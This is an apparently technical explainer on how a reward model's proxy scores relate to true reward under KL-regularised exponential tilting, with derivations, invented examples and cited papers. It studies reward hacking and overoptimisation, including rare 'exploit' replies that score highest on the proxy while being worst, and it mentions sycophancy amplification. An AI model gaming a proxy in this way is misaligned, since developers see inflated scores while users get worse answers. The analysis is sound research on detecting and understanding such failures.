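# How expected true reward at each proxy score shapes gold curves under exponential tilting

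## What are a proxy reward, a gold curve and an exponentially tilted policy?

Exponential tilting reweights a probability distribution by multiplying each outcome's probability by the exponential of its score, then dividing by the new total so that the probabilities sum to one. High-scoring outcomes become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while impossible outcomes stay impossible. Tilting matters for language models because it describes the ideal result of a very common kind of training, in which a developer rewards a model for good replies while keeping it close to where it started.

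A language model answers a prompt by drawing a reply at random, and some replies are much more likely than others. Researchers call this probability distribution over replies a policy, and the *base policy* is the one the developer starts from. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples replies, gives each a numerical score and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The *true reward*, V, is how good a reply really is by the standard of the people it is for. Developers would like to optimise it directly, but it is expensive to measure. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the example of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note. Hospitals can't spare physicians to review every draft in a training run, so developers optimise a cheaper stand-in, the *proxy reward*, U.

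*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply they prefer. The reward model's output is the proxy. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other kinds of proxy now in use. One is an automatic check of answers in mathematics and coding. The other is a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model marks one by one. Even an automatic check is only a partial measure, since the developer may also care about style or length.

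A reward model is always a proxy, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It fits human judgements imperfectly, and the judgements themselves are noisy. In two well-known studies that the paper cites, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

### Gold curves

A *gold curve* plots expected true reward against how strongly the developer has optimised the policy for the proxy reward. The word "gold" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people because measuring the curve with human judgments would have been too expensive.

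In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap judge model to score its replies against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they also tested the model on a separate set of questions and had both the cheap judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, score the replies. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%.

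The stronger judge is also a stand-in for true reward. If it is too harsh or too lenient by a fixed amount, its whole curve shifts down or up, but that shift cannot make the curve bend downwards while the other curve rises. Yang and colleagues concede that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could still mislead them.

*Overoptimisation* is the range in which more optimisation raises proxy reward and lowers true reward. Many papers call the same thing reward hacking.

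### The objective and its solution

Fix one prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability of reply y under the base policy, and π for any other policy. The developer wants the π that maximises

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π[U] is the expected proxy reward under π and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) ), summed over replies y.

The divergence, in nats, measures how far π has moved from the base policy. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite if π ever gives a reply that the base policy never gives. The *KL coefficient* β sets the size of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

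Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or splits it among the replies that tie for the highest score. They argue that this would be bad even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy near the replies on which the reward model is accurate.

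The maximiser has a closed form. Let λ = 1/β, the *tilt strength*, and define

Z(λ) = Σ π₀(y) exp(λU(y)),  π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(λU(y)) / Z(λ).

This π_λ is the *tilted policy*, and Z(λ) is the total that makes its probabilities add up to one. To prove that it maximises the objective, take logarithms in its definition and solve for the proxy reward:

U(y) = β log( π_λ(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z(λ).

Now put this into the objective. The terms in log π₀(y) cancel, which leaves

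E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z(λ) − β·KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence to the tilted policy, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal (this follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1). So the objective is largest only at π = π_λ. Dandapanthula and colleagues give essentially this proof. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted form to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975.

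If one reply scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e^λ, which is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 20 at λ = 3. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the tilted policy. At λ = 0 the tilted policy is the base policy, and as λ grows without limit it concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that the base policy can produce.

The tilted policy is an ideal that real training may not reach. Nobody can sample from it exactly in a full-sized language model, because the normalising total runs over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with the ideal on a safety task and a summarisation task. Two standard reinforcement-learning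 algorithms, PPO and GRPO, earned clearly less reward than the tilted policy would at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n, which draws n replies from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, came close.

### When the tilted policy exists

The definition of π_λ divides by Z(λ), the average of exp(λU) under the base policy, so Z(λ) must be finite. It is finite for a language model with a cap on reply length, because such a model has only finitely many possible replies. It is also finite for any proxy with an upper limit, such as the share of rubric criteria met.

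The condition can fail when a theorist replaces the actual scores with a continuous distribution. Normally distributed scores satisfy it at every λ. But if the chance of a score above u is e^(−u) for u ≥ 0, then Z(λ) is 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1, so no tilted policy exists when β ≤ 1.

If a proxy is heavy-tailed, meaning its extreme scores thin out more slowly than any exponential, Z(λ) is infinite for every positive λ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then raise expected proxy reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence. The policy shifts just enough probability onto replies scoring above a very high threshold t that they occur a fraction c/t of the time. Expected proxy reward rises by roughly c, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The objective therefore has no maximum at any β. Finitely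 many replies can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but Kwa and colleagues count a proxy as effectively heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes (2026)*, an economics paper that uses the same formula for labour markets, also requires the average of |U|exp(λU) to be finite for the maximum to be attained. This condition fails in the borderline case where λ = 1 and scores lie above 1 with density proportional to e^(−u)/u². Z(1) is finite, so the tilted policy exists, but its expected proxy reward and KL divergence are both infinite, which makes the objective infinity minus infinity.

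### A warning about symbols

Papers use β for different quantities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result above with β as the KL coefficient, so a large β means weak optimisation. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) use β for the tilt strength, so a large β means strong optimisation.

| Work | KL coefficient | Tilt strength |
|---|---|---|
| Notation used here | β | λ = 1/β |
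| Rafailov and colleagues; Korbak and colleagues; Kwa and colleagues; *Agentic Monte Carlo* | β | 1/β |
| Dandapanthula and colleagues; Sargood and colleagues | 1/β | β |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | λ | 1/λ |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 1/λ | λ |
| Wang and colleagues | λ | β |

Gao and colleagues use β for something else again, a fitted coefficient that controls how strongly their gold curves bend downwards.

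### Grouping replies by proxy score

The tilted policy depends on proxy scores, and the gold curve is about true reward. The link between them is a conditional expectation: the average of one quantity among the cases where another takes a given value. Here it is

m(u) = E[V | U = u],

the average true reward, under the base policy, of replies whose proxy score is u. Statisticians call such a function a *regression*, and in this sense the word has nothing to do with fitting a straight line. Sargood and colleagues define the same object for several proxies at once and show that it is the best estimate of true reward, in mean squared error, that anyone can make from the proxies alone.

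Take eight invented replies to one prompt, two at each proxy score.

| Proxy score u | First reply | Second reply | Probability of the group | m(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | probability 0.30, V = 2 | probability 0.10, V = 6 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 1 | probability 0.20, V = 4 | probability 0.20, V = 6 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 2 | probability 0.12, V = 9 | probability 0.06, V = 3 | 0.18 | 7 |
| 3 | probability 0.01, V = 4 | probability 0.01, V = 0 | 0.02 | 2 |

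The average weights each reply by its probability. At u = 0 it is (0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 6)/0.40 = 3, whereas the plain average of 2 and 6 is 4. The regression doesn't show how much true reward varies among replies with the same proxy score. For example, m(2) = 7 is the average over all replies with a score of 2, some of which are excellent and others poor. In this example the proxy is a good guide to true reward up to a score of 2 but a bad one at 3.

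The gold curve is G(λ), the expected true reward under the tilted policy. Replies with the same proxy score get the same multiplier, so the last two columns of the table are enough to compute G(λ).

| λ | β | Expected proxy reward | KL (nats) | Share of replies scoring 3 | G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | 0.82 | 0 | 2% | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 5% | 4.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.37 | 12% | 5.20 |
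| 2 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.35 | 38% | 4.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 67% | 3.59 |

As λ increases, proxy reward keeps rising, while true reward rises from 4.50 to a peak of about 5.22 near λ = 1.15 and then falls. By λ = 3, true reward is well below 4.50, because two thirds of the replies now come from a group that the base policy produced one time in fifty.

One can plot the same curve against KL divergence instead of λ. The KL divergence of the tilted policy equals λ times its expected proxy reward, minus log Z(λ). Its derivative with respect to λ is λ times the variance of U under the tilted policy, which is positive for λ > 0 unless every reply has the same score. KL divergence therefore increases with λ, so changing the axis stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally without changing the height of any peak or the order of rises and falls.

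Gold curves come in three main shapes. In a steady gain, every increase in λ buys more true reward, though perhaps less each time. On a plateau, true reward rises and then levels off while proxy reward is still climbing, so that further optimisation moves the policy away from the base for nothing. The last is the rise followed by a fall, as in the table. (Khalaf and colleagues also list an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.)

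When the number of replies is finite, every gold curve eventually flattens because the policy runs out of higher scores to move to. G(λ) then approaches the average true reward of the top-scoring group, which is 2 in the example. Here, "plateau" means a flattening that starts earlier, while the policy can still gain proxy reward.

Which regressions m(u), then, produce which of these shapes as β shrinks towards zero?

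## Why does only the average true reward at each proxy score matter?

A language model can give an astronomical number of replies, and the gold curve averages true reward over all of them. Yet for the eight invented replies above, two columns of numbers were enough to compute it: how often the base policy produces each score, and m(u). The same holds for any base policy and any pair of rewards:

G(λ) = E_λ[m(U)],

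where E_λ is an average over replies from the tilted policy. To prove it, write p₀(u) for the probability that the base policy gives a reply scoring u, and collect the replies by score:

G(λ) = Σ_y π_λ(y)V(y) = (1/Z(λ)) Σ_u e^(λu) Σ_{y: U(y)=u} π₀(y)V(y).

The factor e^(λu) comes out of the inner sum because every reply in that sum has the same score. What stays inside is p₀(u)m(u), by the definition of m. So

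G(λ) = Σ_u p_λ(u)m(u), with p_λ(u) = p₀(u)e^(λu)/Z(λ),

and p_λ(u) is simply the probability of score u under the tilted policy.

The tilt strength λ appears only in p_λ, so stronger optimisation changes how often each score occurs but not the average true reward at that score. In the eight-reply example, the two replies scoring 0 had base probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. At λ = 3 both are much rarer, but the first is still three times as likely as the second, so their average true reward is unchanged.

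Nothing in the argument is special to true reward. It works for a reply's length, or for whether the reply flatters the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula for how far the tilt moves the average of any such feature, and with true reward as the feature it reads

G(λ) − G(0) = Cov₀(V, e^(λU)) / Z(λ),

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the base policy. Sargood and colleagues add that V can give way to m(U) in this covariance, because the other term depends on the proxy score alone.

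### Level-set invariance

A level set is the group of all replies that share a proxy score. Sargood and colleagues prove a lemma that they call level-set invariance: within any level set, the tilted policy distributes its probability exactly as the base policy does. (Their version also allows several proxies at once.)

The proof takes one line. Let w = e^(λU)/Z(λ), the factor by which the tilt multiplies a reply's probability, and let A be any set of replies. Then

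P_λ(A | U) = E₀[w·1_A | U] / E₀[w | U] = P₀(A | U),

where 1_A equals 1 for replies in A and 0 for the rest. Given U, the factor w is a constant, so it comes out of both averages and cancels. The proof never divides by the probability of a single score, which means that it also covers continuous scores, where each exact value has probability zero. The formula for G(λ) follows by averaging V within each score and then across scores, provided that V has a finite average under the tilted policy.

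Statisticians call this property sufficiency. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) and the statistics literature call the set of tilted policies, as λ varies, an exponential family with U as its *sufficient statistic*. This means that someone estimating λ from a reply needs only its score. Tilting an already tilted policy adds the two strengths. The regression is therefore the same on the base policy and on a partly optimised one, and the partly optimised policy produces many more high-scoring replies.

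### What drops out

The variance of V at a given score has no effect on G. Suppose every reply scoring 1 has a true reward of 1, or instead that half have a true reward of 11 and half −9. Users would notice the difference, but m(1) is 1 in both cases, so the gold curve is the same. Random error in a judge's marks also has no effect if it averages to zero at each score.

Rare disasters still count because they lower the average. If one reply in a thousand at some score has a true reward of −1,000 and the others have 1, then m at that score is about zero. A developer who cares more about how often disasters happen than about average quality can set V to 1 for a disastrous reply and 0 for any other. Then m(u) is the share of disasters at score u, and G(λ) is the overall disaster rate.

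The spread of V at a fixed U is different from the spread of U at a fixed V. The second matters a great deal because it determines which replies end up at each score and so shapes m.

The variance of V at a given score does make tilting by the proxy less effective than tilting by true reward. For bounded rewards and small λ, Sargood and colleagues' results imply that tilting by true reward would raise true reward by about λVar₀(V), while tilting by m(U), the best estimate that the proxy allows, raises it by about λVar₀(m(U)). The gap is λ times the average variance of V at a given score, and it arises because the proxy can't distinguish between replies that it scores the same.

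### An example with rare exploits

Consider a base policy with three kinds of reply. Exploits are replies that the proxy rates highest although they are the worst.

| Kind of reply | U | V | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0.0999 |
| Exploit | 2 | −1 | 0.0001 |

At λ = 4, the tilt multiplies the weight of good replies by e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and that of exploits by e⁸ ≈ 2,981. The three weights become 0.9, 5.454 and 0.298, which add up to 6.652, so

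G(4) = (5.454 − 0.298)/6.652 ≈ 0.78.

At λ = 7 the multipliers are about 1,097 and 1.2 million. The weights are now 0.9, 109.55 and 120.26, with a total of 230.71, and

G(7) = (109.55 − 120.26)/230.71 ≈ −0.05.

| λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12.3% | 0.70 |
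| 7 | 0.4% | 47.5% | 52.1% | −0.05 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4.3% | 95.7% | −0.91 |

The regression is the same in every row, with m(0) = 0, m(1) = 1 and m(2) = −1. Up to the peak, near λ = 4.1, increasing λ mostly shifts probability from ordinary replies to good ones. After that, it mostly shifts probability from good replies to exploits. Exploits start out 999 times rarer than good replies, but tilting multiplies the ratio of exploits to good replies by e^λ, so exploits overtake good replies at λ = log 999 ≈ 6.9.

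The fall in the gold curve depends on m(2), which a developer usually couldn't estimate from a sample of 1,000 replies from the base policy, because about nine times in ten the sample would contain no exploits. The proxy would still look very good in this test, since the correlation between U and V is 0.995 under the base policy.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a similar model without the middle group. Good outputs have true reward 0 and proxy reward 0, while bad outputs have true reward −1 and proxy reward γ > 0. The base policy produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. The proxy's average error and mean squared error on base samples are both proportional to ε, so the proxy looks accurate. But by the formula for G(λ), expected true reward falls as soon as λ rises above 0. Bad outputs make up half of the tilted policy's outputs once λ reaches log((1−ε)/ε)/γ, which is about 9.2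 when ε = 0.0001 and γ = 1.

### One prompt at a time

So far there has been a single prompt. A developer trains on many, and the tilt treats each one separately:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x)e^(λU(x,y)) / Z_x(λ),

where x is the prompt and Z_x(λ) is that prompt's own normalising total. Since adding a constant to every score leaves a tilted policy unchanged, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

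Reward models do leave this constant undetermined. Developers usually train them on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that this training depends only on score differences within a prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt may mean the same as a score of 0 on another.

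Each prompt therefore has its own regression, m_x(u), and its own gold curve, and the overall gold curve is the average of the per-prompt curves. Pooling replies from different prompts into one regression can give a badly wrong answer. Take two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely replies.

| Prompt | Lower-scoring reply (U, V) | Higher-scoring reply (U, V) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
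| B | (3, −3) | (4, −2) |

Within each prompt, the reply with the higher proxy score has a true reward one point higher. But across all four replies, the correlation between proxy and true reward is −0.8. Someone who tilted the pooled replies as if they were a single distribution would predict that true reward falls from −1 at λ = 0 to −2.13 at λ = 1.

That forecast shifts probability from prompt A to prompt B, which a policy can't do because it has no control over which prompts it receives. At λ = 1, the real tilted policy gives the better reply 73% of the time on both prompts, and average true reward rises from −1 to −0.77.

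A pooled regression can fail even when the frequency of each prompt is right. Suppose that prompt A keeps its scores of 0 and 1, while another prompt, C, has equally likely replies scoring 1 and 2. The reply scoring 1 has a true reward of 1 on prompt A and 0 on prompt C. Under the base policy, replies scoring 1 come equally from the two prompts, so their average true reward is 0.5. Tilting toward higher scores makes the reply scoring 1 more likely on A, where it is the top reply, and less likely on C, where it is the bottom one. At λ = 2, 88% of replies scoring 1 come from A, and their average true reward is 0.88. Level-set invariance fails for the pool because the weight e^(λu)/Z_x(λ) depends on the prompt as well as the score.

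Subtracting β log Z_x(λ) from every score on prompt x fixes this by making the normalising total 1 for all prompts. The weight then depends only on the shifted score, and the pooled regression on shifted scores is exact. Rafailov and colleagues use the same shift to pick one representative from each class of equivalent rewards. The shift changes with λ, however, so an analyst would generally have to fit a new pooled regression at each tilt strength.

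Pooling can also make a proxy look too good. In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the replies to 378 prompts with six reward models and kept the top 30% of the whole pool. They then subtracted from each score the average score of a separate set of replies to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking of replies within any prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected replies and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original scores had evidently carried some information about which prompts had better replies. That information helps in choosing training data, but it doesn't help a tilted policy, which has to answer every prompt.

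The simplest precaution is to study one prompt at a time. In a synthetic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt so that the scores would be comparable. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank replies within each prompt and average true reward at each rank across prompts. This averaging is exact for best-of-n, because the fraction q of base replies that score lower than the winner has density nq^(n−1) for every prompt. It isn't exact for tilting, because the weight at a given rank depends on how far apart that prompt's scores are.

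### Which methods keep the same regression?

The proof of level-set invariance assumes only that the weight w depends on the reply solely through its score. It doesn't rely on the exponential form, so any method that selects by proxy score alone keeps the same regression.

Best-of-n reweights the base policy's replies by a factor that depends only on their proxy score U(y). For continuous scores, this factor is n·F(U(y))^(n−1), where F(u) is the fraction of base replies scoring below u. For discrete scores, the factor still depends only on the proxy score if ties are broken at random. The same is true of Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random.

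The gold curves for best-of-n and exponential tilting can still differ a lot. With the three kinds of reply above, best-of-100 returns a good reply 99% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.98. Exponential tilting reaches at most about 0.78, whatever its strength. With n = 10,000, best-of-n returns an exploit 63% of the time, and its expected true reward is −0.26. Since m is the same for both methods, their results differ only because they spread probability differently over the three scores.

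Unlike exponential tilting, training a network can change the relative probabilities of replies with the same proxy score, because an update that makes one high-scoring reply more likely also affects replies that resemble it in wording or length. As a result, m may no longer give the policy's average true reward at each score. In the eight-reply example, the two replies scoring 2 have true rewards of 9 and 3, and m(2) = 7. If the policy came to give only the worse of the two, its average true reward at that score would fall to 3, with no change in proxy reward.

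The KL penalty does discourage such drift. A policy's divergence from the base policy is the divergence between their score distributions plus the average divergence within level sets. Divergence within level sets adds no proxy reward, so the ideal policy has none. But the penalty is only β per nat. At β = 0.05, a full nat of drift within level sets lowers the objective only as much as losing 0.05 points of proxy reward would, so the penalty discourages drift least when β is small and optimisation is strongest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related argument, that maximising expected reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes and the KL penalty merely opposes this.

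*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small demonstration with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. Eight random base models were trained with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty. Training brought the share of valid outputs close to 1, but the variety of outputs collapsed and the policies moved away from the target distribution. A tilt would have kept the valid outputs' relative frequencies from the base model, because they all have the same score. Bigram models may be unable to match the target exactly, but the paper presents some that come considerably closer than the trained ones.

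*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal policy can itself be concentrated, for instance when correct answers all earn the same reward. If one of two such answers is 100 times as likely as the other under the base policy, it stays 100 times as likely at every λ. A lack of variety therefore doesn't by itself prove that the mix has drifted. It would be better evidence of drift if a policy earned less proxy reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues found for PPO and GRPO. However, a policy could also fall short by spreading its probability badly across the scores.

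## What makes the gold curve rise or fall at a given strength of optimisation?

The regression stays fixed as λ grows, so the direction of the gold curve at any λ depends on how probability is moving between scores at that point. Differentiating p_λ(u) = p₀(u)e^(λu)/Z(λ) gives

dp_λ(u)/dλ = p_λ(u)(u − E_λ[U]),

because the derivative of log Z(λ) is E_λ[U]. Scores above the current average become more common and scores below it become rarer, faster the further they are from the average. Multiplying by m(u) and summing over scores gives the slope of the gold curve:

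G′(λ) = Σ_u p_λ(u)(u − E_λ[U])m(u) = Cov_λ(m(U), U),

where Cov_λ is the covariance under the tilted policy. Here too V can take the place of m(U), so the curve rises exactly while true and proxy reward are positively correlated among the replies that the policy currently gives, and it falls while they are negatively correlated. At a peak the correlation is zero.

Khalaf and colleagues state the zero-covariance condition for the peak of soft best-of-n, a method that draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λU). The exact slope for this method is the covariance within a pool of n replies, averaged over pools. This slope approaches the formula above as n grows.

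It helps to write the covariance in terms of pairs. If (U, V) and (U′, V′) belong to two replies drawn independently from the tilted policy, then

G′(λ) = ½ E_λ[(U − U′)(V − V′)].

A pair pushes the curve up if the higher-scoring reply is also the better one, and down if it is the worse one. Large differences count for more. For the example with ordinary replies, good replies and exploits, this becomes

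G′(λ) = p_ord·p_good − 2·p_ord·p_exp − 2·p_good·p_exp,

where each p is the current probability of that kind of reply. At λ = 0 the first term is 0.0899 and the other two together take away only 0.0002. At λ = 4 the sum is 0.111 − 0.012 − 0.073 ≈ 0.025, so the curve is still rising, but only just. At λ = 5 it is 0.042 − 0.012 − 0.203 ≈ −0.174. The terms cancel at λ ≈ 4.14, where true reward peaks at 0.78.

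With many prompts, the overall slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A correlation computed across the pooled replies can have the wrong sign, as it did for prompts A and B above.

### How the slope itself changes

Differentiating once more gives

G″(λ) = E_λ[(m(U) − G(λ))(U − E_λ[U])²].

Statisticians call this a third joint central moment. Squaring gives the same weight to scores equally far above and below the mean, and the most weight to the extremes, so G″ is positive if replies with unusually high or low scores tend to be better than the policy's average reply, and negative if they tend to be worse.

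In the three-kind example, the average score at λ = 0 is 0.10, and most of the replies far from it are good, so G″(0) is positive, at about 0.07. The gold curve therefore gets steeper at first, and its slope grows from 0.09 at λ = 0 to 0.24 at λ = 2. By λ = 4 the average score is 0.91. Ordinary replies are then about a point below it and exploits about a point above. Both have lower true reward than average, so G″ is negative, at −0.18. Exploits make up 4.5% of replies at that strength but contribute just over half of this figure.

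The second derivative mixes two effects. Let b_λ = Cov_λ(V, U)/Var_λ(U). This is the least-squares slope, meaning the slope of the best-fitting straight line when one plots the tilted policy's replies with proxy reward across and true reward up. Then G′(λ) = b_λ·Var_λ(U), and

G″(λ) = b_λ·E_λ[(U − E_λ[U])³] + b_λ′·Var_λ(U).

The first term comes from changes in the spread of scores and the second from changes in the fitted line. When m is a straight line, b_λ is constant, but the gold curve can still bend because the spread changes. At a peak, b_λ is zero, so only the second term is left.

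### The exact gain

Adding up all the slopes from 0 to λ gives the total gain, and so does the earlier formula that needs only the base policy,

G(λ) − G(0) = Cov₀(V, w), with w = e^(λU)/Z(λ).

The average of w under the base policy is 1, so G(0) = E₀[V] can be written as E₀[V]·E₀[w]. Since G(λ) = E₀[Vw], the difference G(λ) − G(0) is the covariance of V and w under the base policy.

Sargood and colleagues prove this identity and also credit Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who derive it for any reward used to evaluate the policy. The identity is exact at every λ for which the averages exist. At λ = 4 in the example, w is 0.15 for ordinary replies, 8.2 for good ones and 448 for exploits. The covariance of w with true reward is 0.675, which matches the rise in average true reward from 0.100 to 0.775.

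Putting U in place of V gives the gain in proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this equals

β·[KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_λ)].

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. It is positive whenever the tilted policy differs from the base policy, so ideal optimisation always raises proxy reward, but it is not guaranteed to raise true reward.

### What proxy error costs

The same paper uses the gain identity to compare two policies tilted at the same λ, one by the true reward and the other by the proxy. Let e = U − V be the proxy's error, which assumes that the two rewards are on the same scale. The first policy's advantage in expected true reward is exactly

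Cov₀( V, (e^(λV)/E₀[e^(λV)]) · (1 − e^(λe)/E*[e^(λe)]) ),

where E* is an average over the policy tilted by the true reward. The error enters through an exponential, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the damage grows exponentially as β shrinks and that this explains reward hacking.

That conclusion is too strong. If the error is independent of V under the base policy, the last factor averages to zero at every value of V, so the gap vanishes however large the errors are, although the policy tilted by the proxy needs more KL divergence to reach the same true reward. A gap also doesn't imply that the gold curve falls. For example, a proxy equal to half the true reward leaves a gap at every β, but its gold curve never turns down.

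For bounded rewards the paper also proves an upper limit on the size of the gap:

λ · W · σ_V · √E₀[(U − V)²],

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V under the base policy. W is an upper limit on how many times more likely the tilt can make any reply. If both rewards lie between −B and B, the proof allows W to be the smaller of e^(2Bλ) and one over the base probability of the rarest reply. A proxy with a small enough mean squared error is therefore safe at any fixed λ, but "small enough" can be a very severe demand. In the three-kind example at λ = 4, the actual gap is 0.08 and the limit comes out at 360, although true reward never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

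Another theorem covers ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models. If n models have independent errors that average to zero for every reply, the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. This assumption excludes errors that the models share. For example, if every model gave exploits a score of 2, the ensemble would also score them 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

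One such bias could arise if annotators compare refusals only with other refusals, and full answers only with other full answers. Adding a constant to the score of every refusal then leaves the Bradley–Terry training loss unchanged, so the data can't determine that constant. Unlike a constant added to every reply to a prompt, it shifts probability between refusals and full answers.

### Plotting against KL divergence

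Researchers often plot gold curves against KL divergence instead of λ. Differentiating the KL divergence, λE_λ[U] − log Z(λ), gives the rate mentioned earlier,

dKL/dλ = λ·Var_λ(U),

because the derivative of E_λ[U] is Var_λ(U), by the covariance formula with U in place of V, and the other terms cancel.

Khalaf and colleagues derive this as a special case of a rule for exponential families. Dividing G′(λ) by it gives

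dG/dKL = Cov_λ(V, U)/(λ·Var_λ(U)) = β·b_λ.

As KL divergence increases, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the KL coefficient times b_λ, the least-squares slope of true reward on proxy reward under the current policy. With many prompts, b_λ becomes the average within-prompt covariance of the two rewards divided by the average within-prompt variance of proxy reward.

Plotting the gold curve against KL divergence instead of λ can greatly change how steep it looks, but it preserves the heights and order of the peaks. Suppose scores have a standard normal distribution and m(u) = u. Then G(λ) = λ, which is a straight line. The KL divergence is λ²/2, so against KL the same curve is √(2·KL). Raising expected true reward from 0 to 1 takes half a nat, while raising it from 9 to 10 takes 9.5 nats. On a plot that runs to 50 nats, the right-hand part looks close to a plateau, even though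 expected true reward equals the proxy score everywhere. Plotting against the square root of KL divergence makes the curve straight again.

The change of axis also affects the left-hand end of the gold curve. If the base covariance isn't zero, dG/dKL is infinite at λ = 0, where β is infinite, so the curve starts out vertical. Good and bad proxies should therefore both produce a steep start followed by flattening, and this shape alone is not evidence of overoptimisation.

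The steepness of a fall also depends on whether the curve is plotted against λ or KL divergence. In the three-kind example, the slope against λ is −0.17 at λ = 5 and −0.50 at λ = 7, which is almost three times as steep. Against KL divergence, the slopes at the same two points are −0.21 and −0.28 per nat, so the second is only about a third steeper.

### The square-root law near the base policy

For small λ, the formulas above simplify to

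G(λ) − G(0) ≈ λ·Cov₀(V, U)  and  KL ≈ ½λ²·Var₀(U).

Solving the second for λ and substituting it into the first gives

G − G(0) ≈ ρ·σ_V·√(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between U and V under the base policy. Near the base policy, then, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 buys half as much true reward per unit of √KL as a perfect one would.

Close to the base policy, the two divergences in the Jeffreys formula are both about ½λ²·Var₀(U), so the formula gives a proxy gain of about σ_U·√(2·KL), where σ_U is the standard deviation of U. This is exact at every λ for normally distributed scores, but no square-root law is exact for every score distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe their Jeffreys formula as disproving the earlier belief that proxy reward grows with √KL. Gao and colleagues had observed that pattern in experiments, and Mroueh and Nitsure had since proved that a square-root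 formula is an upper limit when the scores have thin enough tails.

The approximation for true reward applies more narrowly because it holds the covariance at its base value. The next term in the expansion is ½λ²·G″(0), and ρ does not determine its size or sign.

### Why a high base correlation does not protect

In the three-kind example, ρ is 0.995, σ_V is 0.30 and the first slope is 0.09. The table compares the actual gain with the gain the square-root law predicts from these base-policy figures.

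| λ | KL (nats) | Correlation of U and V under the tilted policy | G′(λ) | Actual gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.991 | 0.13 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.48 | −0.63 | −0.17 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
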